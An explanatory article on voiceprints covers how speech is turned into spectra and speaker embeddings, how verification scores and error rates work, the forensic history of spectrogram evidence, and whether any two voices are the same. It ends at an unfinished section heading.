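# Voiceprints as biometric identifiers: how speech identifies people and how data-protection law classifies voice data

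## What a voiceprint is and how it differs from a recording

A voiceprint is a stored representation of a person's voice that software can compare with other speech to recognise the speaker. A voice recording is audio of someone talking, before any analysis of who it is. Call centres use voiceprints to check that callers are who they claim to be, and voice assistants use them to tell the members of a household apart. The difference between a recording and a voiceprint can affect which legal rules apply, because privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) put stricter rules on some voice data than on ordinary personal information.

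The word "voiceprint" originally referred to a spectrogram, a picture that plots the energy in speech across time and frequency. During the Second World War, researchers at Bell Telephone Laboratories studied whether spectrograms could reveal who was talking on enemy radio. In 1962 Lawrence Kersta popularized the word with a method in which examiners compared spectrograms by eye. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace this history in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* and want to reserve the word for historical or critical use, because it suggests a fixed mark like a fingerprint. Legislators and engineers still use the word, which in current systems usually means a short list of numbers.

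### From sound to numbers

Suppose a customer, Anna, leaves a ten-second message on her bank's phone line. If the microphone measures air pressure 16,000 times a second, her message becomes 160,000 numbers, which together form the waveform. The file that holds them is the voice recording. It keeps her words and her voice, along with the effects of her cold, the sound of a kettle behind her and the way the phone alters the sound. It loses only sounds too high for the sampling rate and whatever file compression removes. Playing the file turns the numbers back into sound. Anyone who keeps the recording can also carry out every later stage of processing at any time, possibly with better software than exists today.

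Next, software cuts the waveform into short overlapping slices and measures how much energy each slice has at different frequencies. This produces a short-time spectrum, a modern version of Kersta's pictures. *EffVOC* (Shi, Welker and colleagues, 2026) uses 20-millisecond slices that start every 5 milliseconds, and sums the energy into 80 bands spaced roughly as the ear hears pitch (the "mel" scale). For Anna's message, that gives about 2,000 slices of 80 numbers each, again about 160,000 numbers in total.

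The count is the same, but phase and fine frequency detail are lost. *Scalable Neural Vocoder from Range-Null Space Decomposition* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) writes the step as log(A|S|), where S is the full spectrum. Taking the magnitude |S| discards phase, which is where each wave stands in its cycle. Multiplying by the matrix A then merges neighbouring frequencies into bands, which blurs the fine detail.

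In theory this step is irreversible, since many different waveforms produce the same 80 bands, but a neural network can fill in the missing parts convincingly. Shi and colleagues rebuilt speech from the 80 bands and had eight listeners rate each of 160 files. The rebuilt speech averaged 4.15 out of 5 and the originals 4.20. Heavily overlapping slices make rebuilding easier, so a coarser spectrum would give worse results. But an organisation that deletes its audio and keeps spectra like these still has most of what the recordings contained.

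### The speaker embedding

The next stage discards much more of the information in the recording. A neural network converts the spectrum into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers whose length is the same however long the recording was. The network used in *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets* (Wiepert, Malin and colleagues, 2024) produces 192 numbers. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (Dufour, Magron and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers train a network to identify which of many known speakers produced a clip, then use the values in its last hidden layer, just before the output, as the embedding. To do well in training, the network has to give clips of the same person similar embeddings, and it mostly continues to do so for people who weren't in the training data.

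Experiments can show what information about speech the 192 numbers retain. In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) tried to predict measurable features of speech from the embeddings of seven models. They could predict average pitch and voice quality well, but mostly not speaking rate or the length of individual sounds. The embeddings also contained information unrelated to identity, such as the length of the clip. When the researchers sorted one speaker's clips into short and long ones, a system that used only identity should have done no better than chance at separating the two groups, an error rate of 50%. The actual rates were between 30% and 39%.

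An embedding also retains some information about the words spoken, though too little for a good transcript, and it describes the speaker fairly well. Wang, Qian and Yu (2025), in *What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?*, tested three older kinds of embedding on people reading 30 fixed sentences. A simple classifier identified the sentence from the embedding almost always for two kinds and nearly 95% of the time for the third. Recognising one of 30 known sentences is far easier than transcribing an unknown message, and two of the three kinds kept little or nothing of the word order. The classifier also identified the speaker's gender more than 97% of the time and did better than chance at identifying which of six handsets had made the recording. Earlier work summarised in *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) found that accent and age are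 harder to recover, but age estimates were still within about 4.9 years on average.

Nobody can play Anna's message back from 192 numbers, but ZONOS3-Mini, a speech synthesiser from the company Zyphra, can speak new text in a person's voice from a 192-number embedding alone. In *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026) used a separate speaker-recognition model to compare the cloned speech with a reference clip of the real speaker. The clones averaged 81.2 out of 100 for similarity, and genuine clips of the same speakers averaged 73.8.

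A clone can score higher than Anna's own recordings without sounding more like her, because the score measures closeness to one clip, and a person's other recordings differ from it in mood, room and microphone. Zyphra also used the scoring model in the last stage of training, although the clones had already scored 79.8 before that stage. On recordings made in uncontrolled settings, the genuine clips scored slightly higher than the clones, 79.3 to 77.3. Still, 192 numbers were enough to produce speech that a recognition system places near the right person.

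A recording can still hold more information about a voice than an embedding does. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, cloned voices with another synthesiser, Qwen3-TTS, once from an embedding and once from a clip with its transcript. On clean read speech, the clip produced voices much closer to the originals, scoring 80.2 against 61.5 on their speaker measures. On noisy air-traffic radio, the embedding did slightly better.

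### The stored voiceprint, the score and the decision

If the bank saves Anna's embedding under her account, it has enrolled her, and the saved list of numbers is her voiceprint. Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, likewise describe enrolment as extracting a feature vector from an utterance and storing it in a database. Some systems first average the embeddings of several recordings, which reduces the effect of a bad line or a sore throat. With a single recording, the embedding and the voiceprint can be identical, but someone keeps the voiceprint for later comparison, usually with a label attached. Storing an embedding loses no information, so a stolen voiceprint is as reversible as the embedding it came from, though the thief needs a synthesiser that fits the embedding model. Hwang and colleagues trained their own because existing ones matched only loosely.

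Yang and colleagues object to calling an embedding a voiceprint because the same person produces a different embedding each time she speaks, and the spread of her embeddings may overlap with someone else's. The stored embedding is a sample from that spread, or an average of a few samples. The objection is a sound warning about what the numbers mean, but it doesn't change how the bank uses them.

When someone later rings and claims to be Anna, the system computes a fresh embedding and compares it with the stored one. A common measure is cosine similarity:

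score = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| is the length of a when drawn as an arrow. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score near 0 means they are nearly at right angles.

A single similarity score contains almost no information about the voice behind it, and nobody could work out either list of numbers from a score of 0.96. With many scores, however, an attacker can learn how to get past a voice check. Hwang and colleagues built an attack that submits synthetic speech, reads the returned score and adjusts the next attempt. It succeeded in up to 91.65% of cases with 50 attempts, without any recording of the victim.

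Finally, the system compares the score with a threshold and accepts or rejects the caller. If a bank sets its threshold at 0.50, the system accepts a caller who scores 0.51 and rejects one who scores 0.49. The decision records only yes or no, not how close the score was to the threshold. The operator chooses the threshold, and one that works well at first can work less well later. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Voiceprints to User Entities*, fixed a threshold that let through about 2% of impostors, then tested it on recordings made at increasing intervals after enrolment. The system rejected 29.8% of genuine attempts within a day of enrolment and 55.6% after about a year. A stronger embedding model made far fewer errors, but it also rejected more genuine attempts as time passed.

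### False acceptance, false rejection and the equal error rate

A system can make two kinds of error. It can match recordings of different people, which is a false acceptance, or fail to match recordings of the same person, which is a false rejection. The scores below are invented for ten comparisons, and the system accepts any score at or above the threshold.

| True situation | Scores | Errors at 0.40 | Errors at 0.50 | Errors at 0.60 |
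|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.53, 0.41 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Different people | 0.56, 0.45, 0.30, 0.22, 0.09 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Errors in the upper row are false rejections, and errors in the lower row are false acceptances. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. At a threshold of 0.50, both rates are 20%, so the system's equal error rate (EER) is 20%. A perfect system has an EER of 0%, and one that guesses at random has an EER of 50%.

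The EER is useful for comparing systems because it does not depend on anyone's choice of threshold, but it is a poor guide to any particular use. A bank may be willing to reject some genuine customers to keep fraudsters out, so it would set the threshold well above the EER point. The EER is also an average over people, which can hide large differences between them. Dufour and colleagues tried to match nearly 5,000 speakers whose voices had been disguised by software. In the same set-up, one large group matched almost every time and another large group never did.

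### What different voice technologies need to know

Several technologies process the same audio but extract different information about the speaker. Speech recognition, which turns speech into text, needs no information about who is talking. In the voice agent that Zhang and colleagues built, one model produces the transcript and a separate model computes the speaker embedding. A transcript can still identify someone through the words themselves, as in "this is Anna, calling about my mortgage."

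Diarisation splits a recording into "speaker 1" and "speaker 2". It needs no prior information about anyone, only a way to judge which stretches of speech sound alike, often by computing embeddings. Its labels apply only within one recording, so the same person may be speaker 1 on Monday and speaker 2 on Tuesday. *VocalEyes* (2026) points out, in connection with live captions, that grouping similar-sounding segments does not tell the reader which person spoke.

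Diarised audio does not name its speakers, so the names have to come from another source. *Attendance-guided speaker enrollment across meetings* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2026) uses calendar invitations. The software links similar voices across a series of meetings, then looks for the invitee whose attendance matches each voice. If two people attended exactly the same meetings, the method cannot tell which voice belongs to which name and leaves them unnamed. This matters for privacy because someone who holds both the audio and the invitation list can often name voices that neither source identifies alone, and can then build a voiceprint of a person who never enrolled.

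Speaker verification compares new speech with one stored voiceprint to check a claimed identity. Speaker identification compares new speech with a collection of voiceprints to find whose voice it is, and should allow for no match. Voice cloning needs a sample of the target voice or an embedding of it, but not a name or a comparison with anyone else. Developers often use speaker recognition to check the cloned voice, however.

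### Four meanings of "uniquely identifying"

People who say that a voice "uniquely identifies" someone may mean any of four things.

People who call a biometric trait unique may mean that no two people alive share it. Yang and colleagues argue that current evidence does not support this claim for voices.

They may mean that a system can tell two given people apart. The evidence for this is strong, at least in good conditions. Carbonneau and colleagues compared each of 42 speakers with the others, using clean recordings of read sentences, and found average equal error rates from 0% to 5%. But this is little evidence that every voice is unique, just as being able to tell two grey cars apart doesn't show that every grey car is different.

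When people say that a voiceprint identifies someone, they may mean that a system can find one person in a population. Dufour and colleagues count such a search as successful only if the speaker's own enrolled voice scores higher than every other voice in the pool, and their largest pool held 22,024 people. This is much harder than telling two people apart, because each extra person adds another chance of error. A system with a false acceptance rate of 1% will produce about 100 false matches when it compares one caller with 10,000 strangers.

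Finally, they may mean that somebody can tie a record to a named person. This depends as much on the holder's other information as on the voice. For example, a noisy recording in a file with Anna's full name on it can be tied to her without any voice analysis. Even an excellent voiceprint of an unknown caller isn't enough on its own to name the caller.

Speech scientists mostly measure whether systems can tell people apart or find them. Statutes often use language that fits another meaning of "identifying", or more than one. Yang and colleagues cite a US federal criminal statute that lists a "voice print" as an example of "unique biometric data", which seems to claim that no two people share one. They also cite education regulations that describe voiceprints as records usable for the automated recognition of an individual, which requires only that a system can recognize people by voice. An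 expert and a lawyer can therefore both call a voice "identifying" but draw different conclusions from it.

The difficulty for privacy law is deciding at which stage, between recording a voice and recognising the speaker, special rules begin to apply. They could start with the recording, since everything else can be derived from it, or with the embedding, when software first isolates traits of the speaker. They could also start only when someone stores a voiceprint or uses it to recognise a person. A company that computes embeddings to separate the voices in a meeting, and deletes them an hour later without naming anyone, would be covered by some of these rules but not others.

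## Whether every voice is unique

The argument that every voice is unique has four premises: people differ in anatomy and speech habits, these differences leave measurable traces in sound, the traces are stable enough within one person to be recognised again, and no two people share the same traces. The last premise must hold for a voice to be treated like a fingerprint, but a bank can recognise most of its customers by voice without it.

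### How anatomy shapes a voice

Speech scientists explain how anatomy affects the voice with the source-filter model. The source is the vocal folds, two bands of tissue in the throat that open and close rapidly as air from the lungs pushes between them. Listeners hear the rate of this movement as pitch. The filter is the vocal tract, the passage from the vocal folds to the lips, which weakens some frequencies and strengthens others, called its resonances or formants. Morrison and Thompson, in *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony*, compare the vocal folds to the reed of a woodwind instrument and the tract to its tube. A long vocal tract has lower resonances than a short one, just as a bassoon, with its longer tube, has lower resonances than an oboe.

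For a neutral vowel, like the first sound in "about", the tract behaves roughly like an even tube that is closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips. The resonances of such a tube are:

F = (2n − 1)c / 4L

Here n is the number of the resonance, c is the speed of sound in the tract (about 350 metres a second) and L is the tract's length. A tract of 17.5 cm has its first resonance at 350 / (4 × 0.175), or 500 Hz, and the next two at 1,500 and 2,500 Hz. A tract of 14.5 cm has its first three resonances at about 603, 1,810 and 3,017 Hz. Each is 21% higher than in the longer tract, a difference that software can easily measure.

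Smaller differences in anatomy are much harder to infer from a recording. Lengthening the 17.5 cm vocal tract by one millimetre lowers its first resonance by only 3 Hz. A speaker shifts the same resonance by hundreds of hertz when going from "ee" to "ah", and can lengthen the tract a little by pushing out the lips. So two people's vocal tracts can differ measurably without producing a difference in their recordings that anyone could attribute to anatomy.

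Vocal tracts are irregular in shape, which gives people more ways to differ. *Human Voice is Unique* (Singh and Raj, 2025) cites scans showing that people vary in the angle of the skull base, the depth of the upper jaw and the volume of the throat, all of which affect the resonances. The stiffness and thickness of the vocal folds vary too. There is little doubt that such physical differences affect speech, or that many of the effects can be measured.

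### What speakers learn

Anatomy explains only part of how someone sounds. A bilingual person speaks two languages with the same throat, and people with similar throats can have very different accents, rhythms and pronunciations. Morrison and Thompson point out that families and groups of friends often share speech patterns, and that a person may also have a few habits of their own.

Learning can therefore make voices more alike as well as more different. Two women from the same street may have different vocal tracts but pronounce their vowels the same way because they learned them from the same people. A speech habit also helps to identify someone only to the extent that other likely speakers lack it, so a Scottish accent is a useful clue in Lisbon but not in Glasgow.

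### How much one person's voice varies

A person's DNA and fingerprints hardly change, but nobody says a sentence exactly the same way twice. Morrison and Thompson stress that the speech itself varies, beyond any error in measuring it. Yang and colleagues review decades of research on the causes of this variation. In a flight simulator, harder tasks made people speak louder and at a higher, less varied pitch. Lack of sleep changes the timing of speech, and respiratory infections change the quality of the voice. People also adjust to their listeners, for example by raising their pitch and lengthening their pauses when they talk to babies.

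Voices also change over longer periods. Measurements of Queen Elizabeth II's Christmas broadcasts show that her vowels moved towards a more mainstream pronunciation between the 1950s and about 1970, then changed little through the 1980s. Ageing alters the vocal folds and breath support. Some people change their voices on purpose. Voice training can alter the pitch and formants of transgender women's voices, and a caller can disguise their voice by whispering, speaking in falsetto or putting on an accent. Speakers cannot control every feature equally well, so a disguise may leave some features unchanged.

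Lavan, Burton and colleagues (2018) note in *Flexible voices* that the same person can sound very different when laughing, shouting or whispering, and that most studies of how listeners recognise voices had removed such differences from their recordings. Those studies therefore tested listeners on an easier task than recognising a friend who is shouting across a road.

Voices do carry some lasting information about the speaker. How useful a feature is for telling speakers apart depends on how much it differs between people compared with how much it varies within each person. Suppose Anna's average pitch ranges from 190 to 230 Hz over a week, and Beth's from 200 to 240 Hz. A recording at 215 Hz could come from either woman. If their vowels and voice quality also differ, the features together may separate them even though no single feature does. Voices are therefore stable to a degree that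 depends on the features, the amount of speech and the conditions of the two recordings being compared.

### Twins and other relatives

Identical twins who grew up together are the hardest test of whether voices differ. According to *Multi-parametric analysis of speech timing in inter-talker identical twin pairs*, they are as similar as two people can be in anatomy and social background.

Cavalcanti, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the performance of automatic speaker recognition using twin speech*, tested ten pairs of identical male twins from one dialect area of Brazil. They took a minute of speech from a phone conversation between the brothers and a minute from an interview with each man, and cut the recordings into samples of 5 to 30 seconds. A system using neural-network embeddings of the samples had an equal error rate of 20% when telling a man from his twin with 5-second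 samples, and 10% with 30-second samples. For unrelated men, the rate was about 1% with the shortest samples and close to zero with longer ones.

Similarity varied widely between pairs of twins. With 30-second samples, the least similar pair had an average cosine similarity of 0.39 and the most similar had 0.81. One man from another pair scored only 0.75 when the researchers compared his interview with his own phone conversation, which is lower than the two most similar brothers scored against each other. Each of those brothers scored higher against himself, at about 0.9, so the system had some basis for separating them. But a single threshold low enough to accept the man with the variable voice would also have accepted one brother as the other.

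Ten pairs of men recorded with good microphones are too few to give a reliable error rate for twins in general, but larger studies had similar results. Cavalcanti and colleagues describe an earlier test of 49 pairs, mostly women, in which an older system had equal error rates of about 10% on 5 seconds of spoken digits and 5% on a minute-long poem. In another study they report, of 54 Spanish speakers, similarity declined steadily from identical twins to fraternal twins, other siblings and unrelated people. This suggests that genes strongly influence the features such systems use, although upbringing may explain some of the pattern, because relatives usually also share a home.

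Most twins can be told apart by voice with enough clean speech, even though their anatomy is nearly the same. But some twins' voices differ from each other much less than one person's speech ordinarily varies, and a short or noisy recording may not preserve that difference.

### How well people recognise voices

Most people can recognise a close friend on the phone, but they are less reliable with strangers' voices. Michigan State Police's *Voice Identification Research* describes an experiment that McGehee published in 1937, in which listeners heard unfamiliar speakers and tried to pick out one of them two days later. The share who succeeded was 77% when they had heard two speakers and 46% when they had heard five. Their reliability fell quickly once the gap was longer than two weeks.

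Courts have sometimes trusted jurors to compare voices themselves. In 2013 a US federal court in Puerto Rico excluded an expert on voice comparison because it thought the jury was "perfectly well-equipped" to do the job. Morrison and Thompson consider this confidence misplaced, since listeners vary widely in accuracy and tend to overrate their own ability. According to a more recent study reported by Criminal Legal News, listeners who do not know the speaker are unlikely to do better than a forensic system.

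Listeners' mistakes are weak evidence that voices are not unique. Singh and Raj suggest that voices may seem alike because hearing is limited, or because people usually have to compare a voice with their memory of another. A better instrument might distinguish two voices that a listener confuses.

### Kersta's spectrograms and the reaction to them

The spectrogram seemed to be such an instrument. According to Yang and colleagues, researchers at Bell Telephone Laboratories warned in a classified 1944 report that emotion, microphones, disguise and ordinary variation could all change a speaker's patterns. They proposed comparing many features together, listening to the recordings as a check, and collecting data on how common each feature was. There is no sign that anyone tested the procedure in the field.

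In Kersta's 1962 method, examiners looked for similarities between spectrograms of the same ten common words. He reported that they were right 99.65% of the time in some tests. The notice *Voiceprints, like fingerprints, may be unique and almost unchangeable* (1962) described a task in which trained people sorted shuffled cards into one group per speaker and got more than 97% of about 25,000 decisions right.

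These tests could not support the title, since telling a small set of voices apart does not show that every voice is unique. In Kersta's best-known tests, the right answer was also always among the choices, so the examiner only had to find the closest match, whereas a detective cannot assume that the caller is one of the suspects. According to the Michigan State Police's report, other researchers found much higher error rates, and nobody had turned Kersta's belief in uniqueness into a hypothesis that could be tested on a finite group of speakers.

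Courts began to hear the evidence before scientists had settled the question. In *People v. King*, a California case, Kersta claimed his method was about as accurate as fingerprinting. Seven defence witnesses from relevant fields disagreed, and one presented spectrograms showing that one speaker could produce very different patterns without trying to disguise his voice. Kersta admitted that his process was an art and that his opinion was entirely subjective. In 1968 the appeal court ruled the method too uncertain for cases where a defendant's life or liberty was at stake.

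In *Speaker Identification by Speech Spectrograms*, Denes, Bolt and colleagues (1970) reviewed the evidence at the request of a committee of the Acoustical Society of America. They rejected the comparison with fingerprints because one speaker could produce visibly different spectrograms of the same word, and two speakers could produce similar ones. They also argued that error rates depended heavily on the task and the recordings, so one test could not show how accurate the method was in general.

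Oscar Tosi at Michigan State University ran the largest test. His team recorded 250 men drawn at random from about 25,000 male students and trained 29 examiners for roughly a month. In each of 34,992 trials, the examiners compared an unknown speaker's spectrograms with those of 10, 20 or 40 known speakers. They could not listen to the recordings and had to reach a decision every time.

| Type of trial | Wrong person named | True match missed |
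|---|---|---|
| Like Kersta's: isolated words from one recording session, match always present | about 0.5% | not possible |
| Like police work: words in sentences, later recordings, match may be absent | 5–6% | 10–12% |

Tosi confirmed Kersta's figures for Kersta's conditions but showed that they were a poor guide to accuracy under other conditions. In the first half of the experiment, examiners were right about 96% of the time with isolated words, but only 87% when the known and unknown speakers had said the same words in different sentences. In their 1972 paper, Tosi's team estimated that letting examiners decline to answer would reduce wrong identifications to about 2%, but that examiners would then decide only 74% of cases.

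Michigan State Police accepted that nobody could extend results from Tosi's 250 speakers to millions, but argued that this hardly mattered when detectives had only a few suspects. However, Tosi drew his speakers at random, whereas police may suspect a man because a witness thinks he sounds like the caller. Suspects chosen that way are harder to tell apart than the same number of people picked at random. The force's own casework could not show how reliably examiners did so. Its examiners identified 105 of 673 voices, ruled out 172 and gave no definite opinion on 396. They knew of no wrong identifications, but investigators could not always tell them how a case had turned out.

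In 1976 the FBI asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine voiceprint identification, and a committee of the academy's National Research Council published its report in 1979. According to a summary by Koenig, an FBI special agent, the committee identified the crucial assumption as being that variation within one speaker's voice is smaller than, or different from, variation between speakers. It found this assumption "not adequately supported by scientific theory and data" and urged "great caution" in forensic use. It took no position on whether courts should admit the evidence. Its judgement concerned the premise of stability, so it did not need to decide whether any two people share a voice.

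Judges continued to disagree for years about whether to admit voice comparison evidence. Morrison and Thompson cite a count of published US rulings from 1967 to 1999, of which 22 admitted it and 15 excluded it. A federal appeals court in Washington excluded spectrographic evidence in 1974 because scientists did not generally accept it, while Maine's highest court admitted it in 1978 and let the jury decide how much weight to give it. In 1993 the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision required federal judges to assess for themselves whether expert methods were reliable. In *United States v. Angleton* (2003), a judge held a long hearing under that standard and excluded spectrographic evidence, partly because the method's error rates were unknown and varied widely with the conditions. As of 2016, Morrison and Thompson knew of no later reported case in which spectrographic evidence had survived such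 a challenge.

### From "this is the speaker" to likelihood ratios

An examiner who says "this is the speaker" is ruling out everyone else who could have made the recording. Similarity alone cannot justify that. The examiner also needs to know how common the shared features are, which the Bell researchers had recognised in 1944. Many forensic scientists now express both considerations in a likelihood ratio:

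likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the suspect is the speaker / probability of the evidence if someone else is

Suppose a man who phones in a threat says "car" without sounding the "r". Suppose also that the suspect drops the "r" 90% of the time, and that 10% of the other possible callers would have dropped it. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.10, or 9, which means the pronunciation is nine times as probable if the suspect made the call as if someone else did.

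The answer depends on who the other possible callers are. Morrison and Thompson use the dropped "r" to show that a feature can be unusual in the United States as a whole but common in Boston. If the other possible callers are all Bostonians, and 60% of them would have dropped the "r", the ratio falls to 1.5 and the evidence is almost worthless, even though the two recordings are just as similar as before.

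Even with a ratio of 9, the suspect may be unlikely to be the caller. If 100 people, including the suspect, could have made the call and no other evidence distinguishes them, the odds that it was the suspect start at 1 to 99. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. The starting odds depend on the other evidence, which is for the court to weigh, so an expert who uses the method reports the strength of the voice evidence and not a conclusion about who spoke.

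The likelihood ratio also doesn't require every voice to be unique. An examiner can calculate one even if several people have nearly the same voice, because their existence raises the probability in the denominator. The quality of the result still depends on having recordings from a suitable group of people. Yang and colleagues also want examiners to validate the whole method on speech similar to that in the case, including its microphones, languages and speaking styles.

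The change is far from complete. European forensic institutes have adopted guidelines based on likelihood ratios, but a Chinese police standard from 2017 still lets examiners conclude that two recordings come from the same speaker. In an INTERPOL survey cited by Yang and colleagues, with 91 responses from 69 countries, methods that use spectrograms, with or without listening, were the most common among respondents in Africa, Asia, the Middle East, and South and Central America. A forensic laboratory in the Indian state of Maharashtra still describes the characteristics of a voice as "akin to a fingerprint".

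### Whether any two people share a voice

Singh and Raj make the most explicit case for uniqueness. They list 44 measurable features of speech, including pitch, five resonances and speaking rate, and divide the range of each feature into a few equally likely bins. Two people have the same voice if they fall into the same bin on all 44 features. With q bins per feature there are q⁴⁴ possible voices. For n people, as long as matches are rare, the chance that at least one pair matches is approximately n² / (2 × q⁴⁴). The results for 10 billion people are:

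| Bins per feature | Possible voices | Chance that some pair matches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁴⁴ | 5 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 4 | 3 × 10²⁶ | about 1 in 6 million |
| 3 | 10²¹ | about 5% |
| 2 | 2 × 10¹³ | almost certain |

The conclusion depends on the number of bins, which nobody has derived from data. Singh and Raj acknowledge that their figures are neither upper nor lower limits, and that researchers have not mapped the ranges of these features across the human population. They add that voices may have further features, which would make matches rarer.

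The assumption that the 44 features are independent is a more serious problem. In the tube formula, one length determines all the resonances, so someone whose first resonance is low will tend to have low values for the others too. The list also includes both the five resonances and an estimate of tract length derived from their spacing. Two other entries, "closed quotient" and "glottal closure time", are defined almost identically, as the share of each cycle in which the vocal folds are closed. If the 44 features carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, three bins per feature would give about 3.5 billion possible voices, and some people in a population of 10 billion would have to match.

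The calculation also gives each person one fixed place in the grid, but several of the features, such as loudness and speaking rate, can change within a minute. Someone who starts talking more loudly may move into a different bin and so count as having a different voice. Using more bins makes two strangers less likely to match, but it also makes two samples of the same person's speech less likely to match.

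Measuring real voices avoids some of these assumptions. *Estimating Uniqueness of I-Vector Representation of Human Voice* (2020) estimated how much i-vectors, an older kind of embedding, reveal about who is speaking. The estimates became stable only with more than a thousand speakers and 100 samples from each. Variation within each speaker affected the estimates' reliability most, so a study with one or two recordings per person could be badly wrong however many people it included. The result describes only i-vectors and does not give the chance that two people somewhere have the same voice.

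The evidence therefore supports the premises that people's voices differ and that many of the differences can be measured. It also supports the premise that a person's voice is stable within limits, which researchers have to establish for each use. No realistic sample could support the premise that no two people share a voice, and the existing evidence does not.

Even if researchers recorded a million randomly chosen people and found no matching pair, they could not conclude that every voice is unique. A million people form about 500 billion pairs. By a standard rule of thumb, if N independent trials produce no cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/N, which here is 6 in a trillion. At that rate, some 190 million of the roughly 32 billion billion pairs among the world's eight billion people could still match. These figures are only a rough guide, because pairs that share a person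 are not fully independent. A random sample would also contain very few sets of twins, the people most likely to match.

Recording everyone alive would remove the sampling problem, but researchers would still have to decide how close two voices must be to count as the same. If they allowed for the normal changes in one person's speech, some identical twins might well match. Requiring an exact match would separate everyone, but it would also treat two recordings of the same person as different voices.

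## How machines recognise a speaker and how often they err

A speaker recognition system can work even if some people share a voice, so its error rate is what matters in practice. On clips of celebrity interviews, the best systems now get about one comparison in 800 wrong. In the latest US government evaluation, which includes phone calls, one team's entry got about one in 28 wrong. With half a second of speech, public systems get roughly one in three wrong on average.

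### From Gaussian mixtures to x-vectors

For years, most systems described a voice with statistics. A Gaussian mixture model represents the short slices of a recording as a blend of bell-shaped clusters, each roughly matching one kind of sound. Engineers fitted such a model to speech from many people, then measured how far a new speaker's slices shifted the clusters from their usual positions. An i-vector summarises those shifts in one list of numbers. The i-vector system in *Angular Softmax Loss for End-to-end Speaker Verification* (2018) used 2,048 clusters and produced 600 numbers. According to *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026), i-vectors had an equal error rate (EER) of 8.8% on VoxCeleb, a standard test using clips of celebrities.

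An x-vector system replaces the clusters with a neural network. The network processes the slices, and a pooling layer combines the results into a fixed-length summary, however many slices there are. Later layers turn the summary into an embedding.

### How ECAPA-TDNN computes an embedding

*ECAPA-TDNN* (Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck, 2020) improved the x-vector design, and researchers still widely use the network it introduced. Its input is typically an 80-band spectrum like the one computed earlier from Anna's message.

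The network then applies convolutions over time. A convolution multiplies each slice and some of its neighbours by a set of learned weights and adds up the results, using the same weights throughout the recording. Each of the network's many sets of weights produces a stream of numbers called a channel. The network has three blocks of convolutions. Each successive block combines slices that are further apart, so later blocks cover longer stretches of speech. Each block also scales channels up or down according to the recording as a whole. *Neighborhood Attention Transformer with Progressive Channel Fusion for Speaker Verification* (2024) explains that the network joins the outputs of all three blocks because the simpler features from the early ones can also help identify a speaker.

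Next comes attention-weighted pooling. For each channel, the network decides how much each moment should count, then computes a weighted mean and a weighted spread:

mean = Σ wₜhₜ

spread = √(Σ wₜhₜ² − mean²)

Here hₜ is the channel's value at moment t and wₜ is the weight of that moment. The weights add up to 1. If a channel has the values 2, 2 and 8 at three moments, with weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the weighted mean is 5 and the spread is 3. Equal weights would give a mean of 4. Each channel has its own weights, so different channels can rely on different parts of the recording. A final layer compresses all the means and spreads into the embedding, which usually has 192 numbers.

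During training, the network has one more layer, with one output for each speaker in the training set. The usual set, VoxCeleb2, has 5,994 speakers. The layer holds a reference direction for each speaker, and the network is trained to place every clip closer in angle to its own speaker's direction than to any other. Engineers remove the layer after training.

Most recent systems deliberately make this training task harder by adding a margin. A clip's score is normally cos θ, where θ is the angle between its embedding and the correct speaker's direction. One common version replaces this with cos(θ + m) during training, where m is often 0.2 radians, or about 11.5 degrees. A clip at 40 degrees then scores 0.62 instead of 0.77. To make up for this penalty, the network has to place each person's clips closer together than it would need to just to identify the speaker correctly.

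Wang, Lee and Liu (2022), in *Scoring of Large-Margin Embeddings for Speaker Verification*, found that in x-vectors trained without a margin, most dimensions varied more within one speaker than between speakers. In ECAPA-TDNN embeddings trained with a margin, every dimension varied more between speakers. The second result is close to the assumption that the National Research Council's committee found poorly supported in 1979. A network can make that assumption true for speech like its training data, but perhaps not for other speech.

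### Turning two embeddings into a score

The simplest way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them. It suits margin training, which arranges voices by angle, and it needs no training of its own.

The main alternative is probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA). It uses many recordings labelled by speaker to estimate how embeddings vary between people and between recordings of the same person. It then calculates a likelihood ratio, like the one forensic scientists use, which compares how likely the embeddings are if they came from one speaker with how likely they are if they came from two. If people's embeddings often shift in a particular direction when they change phones, PLDA gives less weight to differences in that direction.

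On VoxCeleb, Wang and colleagues found that PLDA cut the EER of x-vectors, an older type of embedding, from 6.86% to 3.23%. For ECAPA-TDNN, ordinary PLDA raised the EER from 1.28% with cosine scoring to 1.91%, because margin training had already removed much of the variation that PLDA corrects for. A simplified version of PLDA lowered it slightly, to 1.18%.

PLDA can also help when a system faces unfamiliar conditions. Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues, in *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24*, used it because they had recordings of only 20 people from the test setting, too few to train a network but enough to adjust PLDA.

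Many systems also correct the score. One correction compares each recording with recordings of a group of other people to see whether it tends to score high against everybody. Another adjusts for the recordings' quality or length. In *Build a SRE Challenge System* (2022), the two corrections together reduced the EER from 1.06% to 0.86%.

### Systems built on self-supervised models

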